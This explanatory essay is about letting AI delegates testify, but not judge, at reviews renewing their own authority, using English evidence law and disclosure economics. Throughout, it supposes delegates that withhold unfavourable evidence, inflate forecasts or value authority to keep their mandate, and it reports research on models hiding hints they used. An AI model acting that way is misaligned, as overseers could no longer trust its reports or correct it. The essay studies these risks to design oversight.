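# AI delegates as witnesses, not judges, in reviews of their own authority

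## Why may an interested party be a witness but not a judge?

An AI delegate is an AI system that exercises authority on behalf of people, for instance by deciding who receives a permit or a public contract. This authority is called its mandate, and it has a scope (what the delegate may decide) and a term (for how long). When the term runs out, somebody must decide in a renewal review whether the mandate continues, changes or ends. The delegate usually knows more than anyone else about what it did, but it is also an interested party, meaning that it gains or loses by the result.

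English law now lets a person with a stake in a case testify as a witness but not judge it. The ban on judging is older than the permission to testify. For about two and a half centuries, English judges refused to let the parties to a lawsuit testify at all, because they feared that anyone with a stake would lie. Parliament changed the rule only after a long argument, and much of what each side said applies to an AI as well.

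Suppose a city lets an AI delegate award its repair contracts for two years. The delegate compares builders' bids to resurface roads and mend school roofs, picks the winners and approves the payments. Its authority then ends unless a neutral panel renews it. The panel can drive on the roads and read the invoices, but it cannot easily find out why the delegate passed over a cheaper bid, or whether the delegate had noticed that a favoured contractor kept missing deadlines. The delegate may be the only one able to answer these questions, and every answer bears on whether it keeps its authority.

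Two kinds of real arrangement partly resemble this example. In September 2025 Edi Rama, the prime minister of Albania, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement and gradually take over decisions on tenders. The work resembles the delegate's, but a minister's time in office depends on a prime minister and a parliament, not on a neutral panel that has heard evidence. Cities that buy ordinary software do work with fixed terms, since the contract expires and an official decides whether to renew it. The official hears about the software from the vendor, not from the software itself.

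### Four roles in a hearing

A witness gives testimony by stating facts to the judge and answering questions about them. An advocate argues for one side, choosing the facts that help it and urging the judge towards a conclusion. An expert gives an opinion based on skill, often about events the expert never saw, as when an engineer explains why a road surface cracked. The judge, who may be one person or a panel, decides the outcome.

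A delegate can shift between roles within a paragraph. "The contract went to the second-lowest bidder" is testimony, "the lowest bidder would have used thinner asphalt" is expert opinion, and "the panel should therefore renew the mandate" is argument. If the panel then asks the delegate to score its own two years against the city's targets, the delegate is doing part of the judging. The panel has to notice these shifts because it should treat each kind of statement differently. It can check testimony against the logs, data and documents from the two years, and it can ask a second expert about an opinion, but it should give argument no weight as evidence.

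Hearings also differ in who runs them. In an English-style trial, each side picks its own witnesses and cross-examines the other side's, while the judge mainly listens. In an inquiry, the judge or investigator picks the witnesses and questions them, as accident investigators do. A trial run by the parties needs an opponent, and a renewal review may not have one, because the officials who bought the system may be as keen on renewal as the company that built it. In that case the panel must either do the questioning itself or appoint someone to oppose the delegate.

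### The rule against bias

The best-known English application of the rule that nobody may be a judge in their own cause was in a dispute over a canal. William Dimes bought the manor of Rickmansworth in 1831 and claimed strips of land along the Grand Junction Canal. After winning possession of them in court, he put a bar across the water and began throwing in bricks. The canal company sued in equity, the Vice-Chancellor ruled for the company, and Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, upheld the ruling on appeal. Cottenham owned shares in the company, worth several thousand pounds according to the printed report of the case, the House of Lords' *William Dimes* (1852), which adds that Dimes had not known of them.

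In *Dimes v Proprietors of Grand Junction Canal and others* (1852) the Lords set aside Cottenham's decree, although Lord Campbell told the House that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced Cottenham "in the remotest degree". They did so partly to teach lower tribunals to avoid even the appearance of such an influence. The Lords objected only to Cottenham's acting as a judge. They held that his interest did not invalidate the Vice-Chancellor's ruling, and that his enrolment of that ruling, a formal step required for an appeal, remained valid.

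The House of Lords explained the principle more fully in *In re Pinochet* (1999). Lord Hoffmann had sat in an appeal over the arrest of Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former head of state. Amnesty International had joined the appeal to argue against Pinochet's immunity, and Hoffmann chaired a charity that Amnesty controlled. Nobody alleged actual bias or a financial interest. Lord Browne-Wilkinson held that a judge with a relevant interest is automatically disqualified, with no inquiry into whether bias was likely. He also held that the interest need not be financial. It is enough that the decision would promote a cause in which the judge is involved together with one of the parties.

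Both holdings help when the interested party is an AI. It is hard to establish whether an AI system wants to keep its authority, or wants anything. On this reasoning a panel need not do so, because the result decides whether the delegate goes on awarding contracts, and that connection is enough to disqualify it as a judge. Nor would it matter that a delegate owns nothing and cannot profit. The Lords did call the facts of *Pinochet* exceptional, and applying their reasoning to a machine is an argument by analogy. The analogy still has some force, because Hoffmann's tie to Amnesty was through an affiliated body, and a second copy of the delegate on the panel, or another system from the same developer, would have a tie at least as close.

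The rule also covers people who advise the judge. In August 1923 a motorcyclist named McCarthy collided with a motorcycle and sidecar in Sussex, and the local magistrates fined him £10 for dangerous driving. Their deputy clerk, whose duty was to advise them on points of law, was a partner in the firm of solicitors claiming damages from McCarthy for the other driver. When the magistrates withdrew to consider their verdict, the clerk went with them and took the notes of the evidence. The magistrates later swore that they had not consulted him and that he had scrupulously avoided mentioning the case.

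Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, believed them but still quashed the conviction. He held in *The King v. Sussex Justices* (King's Bench Division, 1924) that the answer depended on what might appear to have happened, not on what the clerk had actually done. He said of the clerk, "His twofold position was a manifest contradiction." Mr Justice Lush added that it was irrelevant whether the clerk had influenced anyone, since the fault was his presence at the consultation.

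A city could make the same mistake without noticing. A panel reviewing two years of bids, invoices and inspection reports will want help reading them, and the delegate is the obvious choice. If the panel consults it while deliberating, even just to look things up, the delegate is in the same position as the deputy clerk, and proof that it answered only neutral questions would not cure the defect. Rules that separate judging from other functions guard against this. Hewart allowed one exception: McCarthy's objection would have failed if he had known of the clerk's connection and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal. In the city's case, the people with a right to object include residents and losing bidders, so the panel cannot waive the objection for them.

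English judges still apply both forms of the rule, which Cobb (2024) described in *Justice must be seen to be done*, a High Court judge's lecture for the centenary of the Sussex case. A judge must stand aside if they have an actual interest in the outcome, or if their conduct would lead a fair-minded and informed observer to suspect partiality.

The rule can disqualify the person who understands the matter best, and sometimes it would disqualify everybody. During the argument in *Dimes*, Lord Brougham recalled a case about Serjeant's Inn, a society of senior lawyers, in which all the judges had an interest. He said that nothing was done in that case. A city that wanted an AI on its review panel could face a similar problem if only a few companies made systems that were good enough.

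### The right to be heard

Lawyers pair the rule against bias with the right to be heard, under which nobody should lose a case without a chance to answer the evidence. The right is partly a matter of fairness to the person concerned. It also helps the judge decide accurately, because the person under attack often knows the fact that would change the judge's mind. People dispute whether anyone owes fairness to an AI system, but the argument from accuracy applies either way. Suppose a losing bidder tells the panel that the delegate ignored a complaint about a leaking school roof. If the delegate had in fact passed the complaint to the city engineer the same day, a panel that refuses to hear from the delegate is likely to get the point wrong.

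A right to be heard need not include a right to testify. Under the old English practice, a litigant put his case through written pleadings and counsel's speeches, but a rule of evidence barred him from testifying, so the court heard his arguments without his knowledge of the facts. That would be close to the worst arrangement for a renewal review, because the panel could more easily do without the delegate's arguments than its knowledge of the facts.

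### How English law came to hear interested witnesses

*The Common Law Prohibition on Party Testimony*, an essay in the Virginia Law Review, recounts that between about 1600 and 1850 neither side could testify in a civil suit and the defendant could not testify in a criminal case. The bar also covered any other witness with an "interest" in the outcome.

Jeremy Bentham, the philosopher and legal reformer, attacked the whole scheme of exclusion. In *Rationale of judicial evidence, specially applied to English practice* (1827), he argued that a court should exclude evidence only where the delay and expense of getting it would probably outweigh its value. The risk of deception did not justify exclusion, because courts should test doubtful testimony instead. In *The Works, Volume VI* (1843), Bentham listed the things that make testimony more trustworthy: punishment, shame, interrogation, counter-evidence,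 writing and publicity. He classed two revered devices, the oath and exclusion itself, as false securities.

Parliament admitted interested witnesses in three steps. The first, in 1833, covered witnesses who counted as interested only because the verdict could later serve as evidence for or against them in a dispute of their own. Section 26 of the *Civil Procedure Act, 1833*, in the Irish Statute Book, required the court to hear these witnesses but barred anyone from later using that verdict for or against them. This removed the witness's stake in the verdict, so the court could hear the testimony. The same method does not work for a delegate at its own review, because the delegate's stake is what the panel has met to decide.

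By 1842 the remaining rule against interested witnesses had few defenders in the House of Lords. Lord Denman proposed to abolish it for witnesses who were not parties, and in the debate on 8 March, recorded in Hansard, the Lord Chancellor made fun of its results. A direct interest of one shilling disqualified a witness. Yet an only son almost certain to inherit an estate worth £20,000 or £30,000 a year could testify for his father in a suit about that estate, because his interest was not yet a legal certainty. Judges were excluding witnesses on a technical ground that had little to do with the temptation to lie.

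Denman's reform became law in 1843. The UK Parliament's *Evidence Act 1843* explains in its preamble that the people who decide a case should have full information about the facts and should judge for themselves the credit of the witnesses and the truth of the testimony. Competence means permission to testify at all, while credit means how far the listener believes the witness. The clearest statement of how interest affects each is a proviso on defendants in courts of equity, preserved in the Irish Statute Book's *Evidence Act, 1843*. Under it, a defendant's interest was no longer a valid objection to the testimony and counted only as affecting the defendant's credit.

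The parties and their spouses still could not testify. Bickham Escott, who had doubts about the bill, told the Commons that they would have to admit plaintiffs and defendants next. The Solicitor-General did not treat this as an objection, according to Hansard's summary of his speech on 17 August 1843. He said the existing law excluded interested witnesses exactly where their evidence was most desirable, and that the right course was to examine them and trust the jury to judge after cross-examination.

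Eight years later, in a speech on 11 April 1851 recorded in Hansard, Lord Brougham asked the Lords to let the parties themselves testify. He addressed the main objection, that parties would commit perjury. Excluding a dishonest party did not stop him, Brougham argued, because he could get others to lie for him. A hired or loyal witness learns one piece of the story and stays within it, whereas a party knows the whole matter and has to answer questions on all of it, so a cross-examiner has more chances to expose a false account. The opposing party, who was also there, can contradict him in testimony. The law also already accepted sworn written statements from parties, which lawyers drafted in private and no one cross-examined. Brougham thought these far more open to falsehood than a party's testimony in open court.

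The doubters also drew on experience. In 1842 Lord Campbell had said that as an arbitrator he sometimes examined the parties, but "never without repenting that he had so done", since people swearing for themselves forgot right and wrong and said what served them best. The Lord Chancellor of 1851, a former solicitor, said that no trusted arbitrator would examine the parties. He observed that those who knew most about a transaction also had the greatest interest in misrepresenting it. He also worried that some witnesses could "tell a falsehood with all the grace of truth", while an honest but slow one would stumble and look guilty. Brougham answered that the same complaint would disqualify every witness, and that a judge could correct for it.

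The experience of the new county courts seems to have mattered most. These courts, which handled claims up to £50, had already let parties testify for four years and had dealt with more than 1.8 million cases. The Law Amendment Society questioned their judges, and of 46, only one thought the practice harmful and two opposed extending it to all courts. Campbell admitted that judges had told him in conversation that they could not do justice without it, and by then he leaned towards reform.

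The survey deserves some caution because it recorded how satisfied the judges were, and a judge deceived by a lying party would also be satisfied. One of Brougham's statistics has the same weakness. A Lancashire judge had counted 64 cases in which the defendant disputed the whole claim, and had found for the defendant in 27 of them. Brougham took this as a sign that the defences were mostly honest, but successful lies would have produced the same number. The county courts' experience did show that hearing the parties was workable and that many small claims could not have gone ahead otherwise, but it could not show how often the parties lied.

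Parliament passed the bill that August. The *Evidence Act 1851*, in the Irish Statute Book, made parties to civil cases "competent and compellable", so they could testify and their opponents could force them to. It also let the common-law courts order a party to show relevant documents to the other side, which had previously required separate proceedings in equity. People on trial for crimes still could not testify for or against themselves. For the city, the compulsion and the documents matter as much as the permission, because a delegate that testifies only when it chooses, about files nobody else has seen, avoids the obligations that the Act placed on parties.

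Less than eleven months later Brougham and Campbell sat together in *Dimes* and helped undo the Lord Chancellor's decree. This was consistent, because an interested witness's testimony still goes to somebody without a stake, who can discount it or look for confirmation elsewhere before deciding. Nobody is left to do that when the judge has the stake.

### What the reformers relied on and an AI lacks

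Without claiming that parties are honest, Brougham argued that a public trial places enough checks on them to make hearing them safer than not hearing them. His checks largely match Bentham's list, but some of them weaken or disappear when the party is an AI.

Punishment shows the difference between a litigant and an AI delegate most clearly. A litigant who lied in 1851 risked prison, a loss separate from the lawsuit. A city cannot imprison a delegate. It can end the delegate's mandate, but the mandate is already at stake in the review, so a delegate that expects to lose it by telling the truth risks nothing more by lying. The city could fine the developer, which has money and can be deterred, but the developer is not the witness and may not know whether the testimony was false. Retraining or shutting down the system would be a separate loss, but whether the prospect of either keeps a given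 AI honest depends on how that system behaves. Nobody can assume that it does, as Parliament could assume that litigants feared prison.

Shame is also a weak check on a delegate's testimony. Brougham quoted a county court judge who thought that people in open court were very reluctant to say anything that would make their neighbours suspect them of perjury. A delegate has no neighbours, but a reputation can attach to the model or its maker, and a developer might lose contracts in twenty cities after a lie is exposed in another. That risk gives the developer a reason to build an honest system, and an equally good reason to keep quiet once something has gone wrong.

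The loss of the oath matters less, at least on Bentham's view that it never secured much. *The Transformation of the Civil Trial*, an article in the Arizona Law Review, says that the spiritual weight of third parties' oaths did affect the outcome of trials before the reform, and argues that admitting the parties as witnesses turned the trial into a search for facts. An AI can recite an oath, but a panel would have no reason to give it that kind of weight.

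Questioning still works as a safeguard when the witness is an AI delegate, and in one respect it works better. The delegate made every award over the two years, so the panel can question it about all of them, and Brougham thought this kind of exposure dangerous to a liar. The Lord Chancellor's worry about graceful falsehood also becomes more serious, though, since a system that writes fluently on any subject will seldom stumble in the way that used to alert a jury. The form of the questioning matters too, because a city that only reads the delegate's written report before voting has gone back to the private sworn statement, with no one to press the witness on what it left out.

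Publicity constrains the judge rather than the witness. Bentham, whom Cobb quotes, said that it "keeps the judge himself, while trying, under trial", and an open hearing would put the panel under the same scrutiny whatever kind of witness appeared before it. A written record also helps, provided that someone other than the delegate controls the logs.

Excluding the delegate would not avoid these difficulties. The developer's staff would describe its work instead, much as a manufacturer's foremen and clerks used to testify when the manufacturer could not. The staff would have their own stake and would know less about the work.

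The most serious gap is in counter-evidence. Brougham could promise that a lying party's adversary "will assuredly contradict him if he falsely swears" because a lawsuit normally has two sides who both lived through the events. In the city, the losing bidders know their own bids and each contractor knows its own sites, but no one else followed the delegate through two years of awards. Unless the city gives some person or system the access and skill to do that, there may be no one who can contradict a false answer about the delegate's work as a whole.

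## When do interested parties bring out the truth?

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied when a decision maker can learn the truth from interested parties, with or without an opponent to contradict them. Their answers depend heavily on what the decision maker can check. Verifiable evidence is anything a witness can withhold but cannot fake, such as a payment record that the panel can compare with the bank's copy. Many of a delegate's statements are not verifiable in this sense. For example, no document can settle the claim that "the cheaper bidder would have missed the deadline," because it describes something that never happened.

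### When silence counts against the witness

Suppose the quality of the delegate's two years of work is a number between 0 and 1, and the delegate has verifiable evidence of the exact number. It can show the evidence or withhold it. The panel will grant a wider mandate if its estimate of the quality is higher, so the delegate wants that estimate to be as high as possible.

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a witness in this position discloses everything. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) summarise the reasoning in *Disclosure and Choice*. A witness with the best possible evidence will show it, because a silent witness would be grouped with those who have worse evidence. Silence then rules out the best case, so the witness with the second-best evidence also gains by speaking, and so on down the scale. Smith's Stanford course notes, *Disclosure and Financial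 Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only students above 3.8 showed their grades, an observer would guess 2.9 for the rest, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to show theirs. Once they do, the guess for the silent students falls to 2.45, and those above that figure gain by disclosing too.

The process stops only at the lowest quality. If every delegate below some quality T kept quiet, the panel would assume that a silent delegate was of average quality for that group. That average is lower than T, so a delegate just under T would gain by showing its evidence.

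A panel that reasons this way needs neither a rival expert nor a threat of punishment, but it has to know what the delegate could have shown. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found that competition between interested parties may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed about the subject and what the parties want. When the decision maker is neither, competition is not generally sufficient to bring out all the relevant information, contrary to common belief, although sharply opposed interests can make up for some of the missing knowledge. A panel that has never heard of the city's complaints log will not notice that the delegate left it out, but a losing bidder might tell them.

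Silence is also not always bad news. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) cites studies in which the top business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings, and the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. The article's explanation is that a speaker who is unsure what the audience prefers may find silence safer. A delegate could be in that position if it did not know whether the panel cared more about low prices or punctual repairs.

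Disclosure may also bring losses, for instance if the logs reveal the developer's trade secrets. In the simplest model in Smith's notes, a witness speaks only if the gain is at least as large as the loss. If quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the loss is 0.1 on the same scale, the worst fifth of delegates stay silent.

### When the witness may have nothing to show

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers are reluctant to publish information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. He argued that investors do not know whether a silent manager has any information. A manager who has none cannot prove it, so a manager with bad news can pass for one with no news.

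The same thing can happen in a renewal review if logs sometimes go missing. Suppose the delegate has a one-half chance of holding evidence of its quality, and the panel cannot tell whether it does. All qualities from 0 to 1 are equally likely. Let T be the quality below which a delegate with evidence keeps quiet. Among all delegates, one half have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. A further T/2 have evidence and hide it, and their average quality is T/2. The panel's estimate for a silent delegate is the average over both groups:

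(½ × ½ + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (½ + T/2) = (1 + T²) ÷ (2 + 2T)

A delegate with quality exactly T must do equally well whether it speaks or keeps quiet, so this estimate has to equal T. That gives T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

A delegate that could prove a quality of 0.1 therefore says nothing, and the panel estimates its quality at 0.41. About 29% of silent delegates are hiding something. The other 71% are underrated as a result, because their true average is 0.5 and the panel puts them at 0.41 too. The panel cannot solve this by assuming the worst of every silent delegate. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that this degree of scepticism is inappropriate when some of them really have nothing to disclose.

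Better record-keeping helps, but slowly. If the chance of having no evidence is p, the same calculation gives T = √p ÷ (1 + √p). Delegates below 0.24 stay silent when evidence is missing in one case out of ten, and those below 0.09 still do when it is missing in one case out of a hundred.

The problem is worse for a panel that can only renew or refuse. If it renews whenever its estimate is at least 0.4, every silent delegate keeps its mandate, including the one at 0.1. If it raises the threshold to 0.6, it refuses every silent delegate, including excellent ones whose logs disappeared.

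Real managers disclose bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for being forthcoming, or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. The basic models leave out both motives because they assume that managers care only about the short-term share price. A city could try to put similar pressure on a delegate, for instance with audits after the renewal, but that works only if something the delegate responds to is still at risk by then.

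### What a rival with the same evidence changes

The panel could also hear from a rival expert who gains when the panel's estimate falls and who has whatever evidence the delegate has. The delegate would show any result better than the estimate it would get by staying silent, and the rival would show any result worse than that, so all the existing evidence would come out. If both stayed silent, the panel could conclude that there is no evidence, and its estimate would rise back to 0.5. The rival would expose the delegate whose result is 0.1, and the panel would no longer mark down the delegate whose logs are missing.

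It matters that the rival has the same evidence as the delegate, not just an equal amount. Suppose each side independently had a one-half chance of finding the evidence. The panel's estimate for silence would still be 0.5, but the delegate could sometimes hide a bad result that the rival had not found.

A rival also affects how the delegate behaves before the review. Ben-Porath and colleagues give the example of an agent who secretly chooses between a safe project worth 4 and a gamble equally likely to be worth 0 or 6, so 3 on average. The agent cares only about what an observer believes the project is worth, and may or may not receive evidence of the result. An observer who expects the safe project and sees no evidence assumes the project is worth 4. An agent who has switched to the gamble can then show a 6 and hide a 0, and does better than 4 on average. When the chance of evidence is no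 more than one half, the only equilibrium has the agent gambling and the observer expecting it. The observer's average belief is then 3, so the agent ends up worse off than if it could have committed to the safe project. A delegate in this position would choose an experimental road surface that may last for decades or crack in its first winter over one that reliably lasts ten years, because the panel would tend to hear only about the roads that lasted.

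If a hostile challenger controls the evidence instead, the agent becomes too cautious. When the agent and the challenger are equally likely to have evidence, the agent picks the project with the highest expected value, whether or not they tend to have evidence at the same time. Nearly equal chances also help. Under the formulas in *Disclosure and Choice*, an agent that cares only about the observer's belief and has a 0.5 chance of having evidence achieves at least two thirds of the best project's value when there is no challenger. This minimum rises to about 86% with a challenger who has a 0.4 chance, and to 100% with one who has a 0.5 chance.

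Ben-Porath and colleagues apply the model to an incumbent politician seeking re-election, and suggest that the best available remedy is probably to give the challenger equal access to information. A delegate normally has far better access to its own records than anyone else, so the city should worry more about hidden gambles than about timidity. It also should not be reassured by meticulous logs. In the model, an agent wants as much evidence as it can get because it can always hide what it dislikes, and a delegate can do the same with logs that only it can read.

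### Two partisans or one neutral investigator

Sometimes the evidence does not exist until somebody inspects the roads and interviews the bidders. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, gave a reason for hiring two partisans to do this instead of one person who covers both sides, and Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate it in *Sequential Advocacy*. Neither effort nor evidence can be verified well enough for a contract to reward it, so investigators' pay has to depend on the decision. Evidence for a change and evidence against it cancel out, and the decision maker then leaves things as they are. A single investigator who finds both therefore earns no more than one who finds nothing.

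Paying one investigator to search for evidence on both sides can cost more than paying two partisans, as an invented example shows. Suppose the panel can widen the mandate, narrow it or leave it alone. Searching one side costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.4. A lone investigator receives a bonus if the panel changes the mandate in either direction. Her chance of the bonus is 0.4 if she searches one side and 0.48 if she searches both, since she loses it when both searches succeed. The second search adds only 0.08, so the bonus must be 12.5 to make it worthwhile, and the city expects to pay 6 for work that costs 2. Now suppose the city hires two partisans and pays each only if the panel moves her way. If both search, each has a 0.24 chance of winning, and a partisan who doesn't search has none. A bonus of about 4.2 is therefore enough, and the city expects to pay 2 in total. If each search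 succeeded more than half the time, a second search would lower the lone investigator's chance of a bonus, so no bonus could persuade her to do it.

This is an argument against paying a neutral investigator by results, and it has less force against a salaried inspector with professional pride. Other models extend the argument. Kim (2014), in *Partisan Advocates*, allowed contracts that reward the information itself and still found partisans cheaper to hire than impartial agents. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, found that hearing two opposed parties was better than letting the arbitrator investigate alone, even when the arbitrator was on average as well informed as the parties. This was because the arbitrator could place the burden of proof on one side and learn from its failure to meet it.

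The case for partisans is mixed, however. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, found that neither adversarial nor inquisitorial procedure is always better. In their model, the adversarial judge compares each side's most favourable piece of evidence, whereas an ideal investigator averages a neutral sample. A panel that has seen the delegate's best road and its worst road may still know little about the other two hundred. But partisans may also restrain each other's dishonesty. Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, let the parties distort evidence at a cost to themselves, and found that each party distorts less when both testify than when it testifies alone.

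The order of the search matters too. If both partisans search at once and one finds something early, the other can no longer win outright and will stop looking unless she is also paid for defending the status quo. Searching in turn takes longer, but Beniers and colleagues show that it is cheaper, because the decision maker can set the second partisan's reward after seeing what the first has found. This would suit a renewal review, because the delegate already has most of its evidence and can present it first. The city can then use that evidence to set the rival's reward. Experiments can test whether judges decide better after hearing two AIs argue.

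### Claims that nobody can check

None of this reasoning works for statements that the speaker can make without effort or penalty and the judge cannot verify, which economists call cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed a well-informed sender whose interests differ from the receiver's. In equilibrium the sender reveals, in effect, only which interval the truth lies in.

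Suppose again that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but now the delegate cannot prove anything. It wants the panel to rate it 0.1 higher than it deserves, and it dislikes being overrated by more than that, perhaps because it would be given work it could not do. The most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The panel responds with the average quality in each range, 0.15 or 0.65. A delegate at exactly 0.3 would like a rating of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it is indifferent between the messages. A finer scale would not work, because delegates near each boundary would claim the higher grade. If the delegate wanted to be overrated by 0.25 or more, no message would be informative.

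According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can be fully honest when their interests match the listener's, but talk is worthless when those interests are completely opposed. Cheap talk also tells a panel nothing when a delegate wants the highest possible rating regardless of its own quality, because every such delegate would send whichever message earned the higher rating. Real testimony usually falls somewhere between proof and cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats these as the ends of a continuum, where a statement's position depends on how much lying hurts the speaker. Punishment and shame are weak checks on an AI, so its testimony falls closer to the cheap-talk end.

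### Paying for an accurate forecast

Some claims that nobody can check today can be checked later. The panel could ask the delegate for the probability that it will succeed if renewed, where success might mean finishing 90% of repairs on time, and reward it at the end of the next term according to the forecast's accuracy. The city should define success, since a delegate that sets its own test can steer the result. A scoring rule converts a forecast and an outcome into a reward, and it is proper if a forecaster who cares only about the reward does best by reporting its true belief. One well-known proper rule gives a reward of 1 minus the squared error, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A delegate whose true chance of success is 0.4 would receive 0.76 on average by reporting 0.4, and less by reporting any other number.

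That calculation assumes that the delegate always receives its score. But a panel that renews a delegate only if its forecast is at least 0.5 can score only the delegates it renews, because it never learns how the others would have done. The delegate with a 0.4 chance therefore scores 0 if it reports honestly. If it reports 0.5, its squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, so it scores 0.75.

A fixed payment of 0.75 on non-renewal removes the gain from exaggerating. Reporting 0.5 earns 0.75 regardless of the true chance, so no delegate below the threshold can do better by inflating its forecast. Delegates above the threshold expect more than 0.75 from an honest forecast, so they still prefer renewal. A larger payment would give some delegates a reason to understate their chances and collect it. At 0.8, this would apply to any delegate with a true chance between 0.5 and about 0.72.

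The fixed payment removes the delegate's gain from exaggerating but does not penalise exaggeration, so any other reason to want renewal makes exaggerating worthwhile again. Suppose the delegate values authority itself at 0.2 on the same scale. It could do so without craving power, for example because it wants to finish a repair programme it has started.

| Rewards for a delegate with a true chance of 0.4 | Reports 0.4, not renewed | Reports 0.5, renewed |
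|---|---|---|
| Score only if renewed | 0 | 0.75 |
| Fixed 0.75 on non-renewal | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The same, with authority worth 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters with a private stake in the decision. For example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, in which case she will rent a banquet hall whose owner is related to the weather forecaster. Boutilier proposes paying the forecaster an amount that, added to the forecaster's private benefit, produces a proper scoring rule. The city could do the same by paying 0.95 on non-renewal if it knew the delegate valued authority at 0.2.

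Boutilier shows that a decision maker who does not fully know the private stake cannot in general guarantee a truthful report, but can limit the damage. This helps the mayor more than the city. The mayor finds out whether it rained wherever she held the ceremony, so she can score every forecast and penalize bigger lies more. Under the squared-error rule, raising a forecast from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the forecaster's expected score by 0.01, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers it by 0.16. If she slightly misjudges the private stake, only forecasters close to the threshold are tempted to lie. The city pays the same sum to every delegate it refuses, so if it underestimates the value of authority even slightly, every delegate below the threshold gains by exaggerating, including one that is almost certain to fail.

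### Decision scoring rules

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask which payment rules make an expert honest when the decision maker follows the expert's recommendation and sees only the outcome of the recommended option. They show that an ordinary scoring rule can reward the expert for recommending a bad option. Suppose the best option has ten equally likely outcomes, while a bad option leads to one bad outcome for certain. Under a standard quadratic rule, an honest forecast earns an average of 0.1 for the best option and 1 for the bad one, so the expert recommends the bad one. A delegate scored this way might recommend a mandate limited to jobs simple enough for it to predict the results perfectly.

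Their main result is that a proper rule can strictly reward honesty only about which action is best and how much the decision maker can expect to gain from it. It cannot also reward the expert for being right about the spread of outcomes or the chance of a particular one without distorting the recommendation. Every proper rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project, so the expert wants the project to succeed. If the price rises with each share, the expert buys until the next one costs more than it is worth, and the number bought reveals the expected value.

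The city could apply this by giving the delegate a share in the success of road repairs, whoever runs them. Suppose the human officials who would take over have a 0.5 chance of success, which is why the panel set its threshold there. Under one simple rule, an expert who claims an expected value of m receives m times the actual result, minus half of m squared. A delegate with a 0.4 chance that recommends the officials and correctly puts their chance at 0.5 earns 0.125 on average. If it recommends itself and claims 0.5, it earns 0.075. It now earns 0.05 more by being honest, so it will give up its mandate if it values authority at less than that. Ten times as many shares would outweigh a value of up to 0.5 but cost ten times as much, whereas making the scores and the fixed payment ten times larger would leave them tied. The city would have to measure the officials' results and keep rewarding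 a delegate it had dismissed. A delegate whose chance was only just below 0.5 would still lose very little by exaggerating.

Chen, Kash and Ruberry found a way to obtain honest forecasts for every option, but it requires the decision maker to choose partly at random, so that every option has some chance of being taken. The decision maker then divides each score by the probability of the option it took, to make up for the forecasts it never tests. If a city gave a delegate with poor prospects a one-in-a-hundred chance of renewal and the lottery renewed it, the city would have to multiply the delegate's score by a hundred and let it award real contracts for two years. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) avoids the lottery by using at least two forecasters and making one's gain the others' loss. If the decision maker relies on the most favourable forecast for each option, it chooses the best option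 in equilibrium. But a delegate that values its mandate for its own sake can gain something besides its score, so the gains and losses no longer balance.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also conclude that when several experts might each hold information that changes the decision, none of them should be able to profit if the project goes badly, as a short-seller does when a share price falls. A rival expert who earned money whenever a renewed delegate failed would have a reason to help a bad delegate win renewal. So the city should not let the rival bet on failures in the next two years, but it can safely pay the rival for reporting verifiable faults in the past two years' work.

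## How reliable is an AI's account of its own work?

In economists' models of disclosure, a witness knows the facts and chooses which to reveal. An AI's self-report (a statement about its own actions, abilities or aims) can be unreliable for other reasons. The AI may not know the answer, its training may have taught it to sound successful whatever happened, or it may mislead on purpose.

Suppose the delegate tells the city's panel that it read every bid for the school roofs, but it did not. If it has merely lost track of what it read, the panel can use the logs to establish which bids it read. If it tends to overstate its success, the panel should discount all its favorable reports about its own work. Deliberate concealment would be worse, because the false statements would cluster where the panel is least able to check them.

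### What a model can know about itself

Anyone with the logs can see which bid the delegate chose, but explaining why it passed over a cheaper one requires knowledge of the computation behind the choice. The delegate is a better witness to that computation than an outsider only if it has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets strict conditions for introspection in language models, the text-producing systems that developers use to build AI agents. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate and depend on that state, and the model must register the state before putting it into words. These conditions exclude some accurate reports. A model may correctly describe itself as a transformer, the standard design for such systems, only because it learned the description in training. It may also infer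 its state from what it has just written, as any reader could.

Researchers test whether a model's reports about itself are accurate by altering its internal activity and then asking the model about it. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) changed hidden states while keeping the visible text the same, and the model's reports tracked the change. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models predict their own behaviour better than other models can.

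Other results are negative. For *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers injected a "pain" state into language models. The state changed the models' behaviour, and they could learn to name it without error. But when simply asked, the models reported it no more often than in matched control runs, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed and describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in a model's instructions. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the working a model writes out before it answers.

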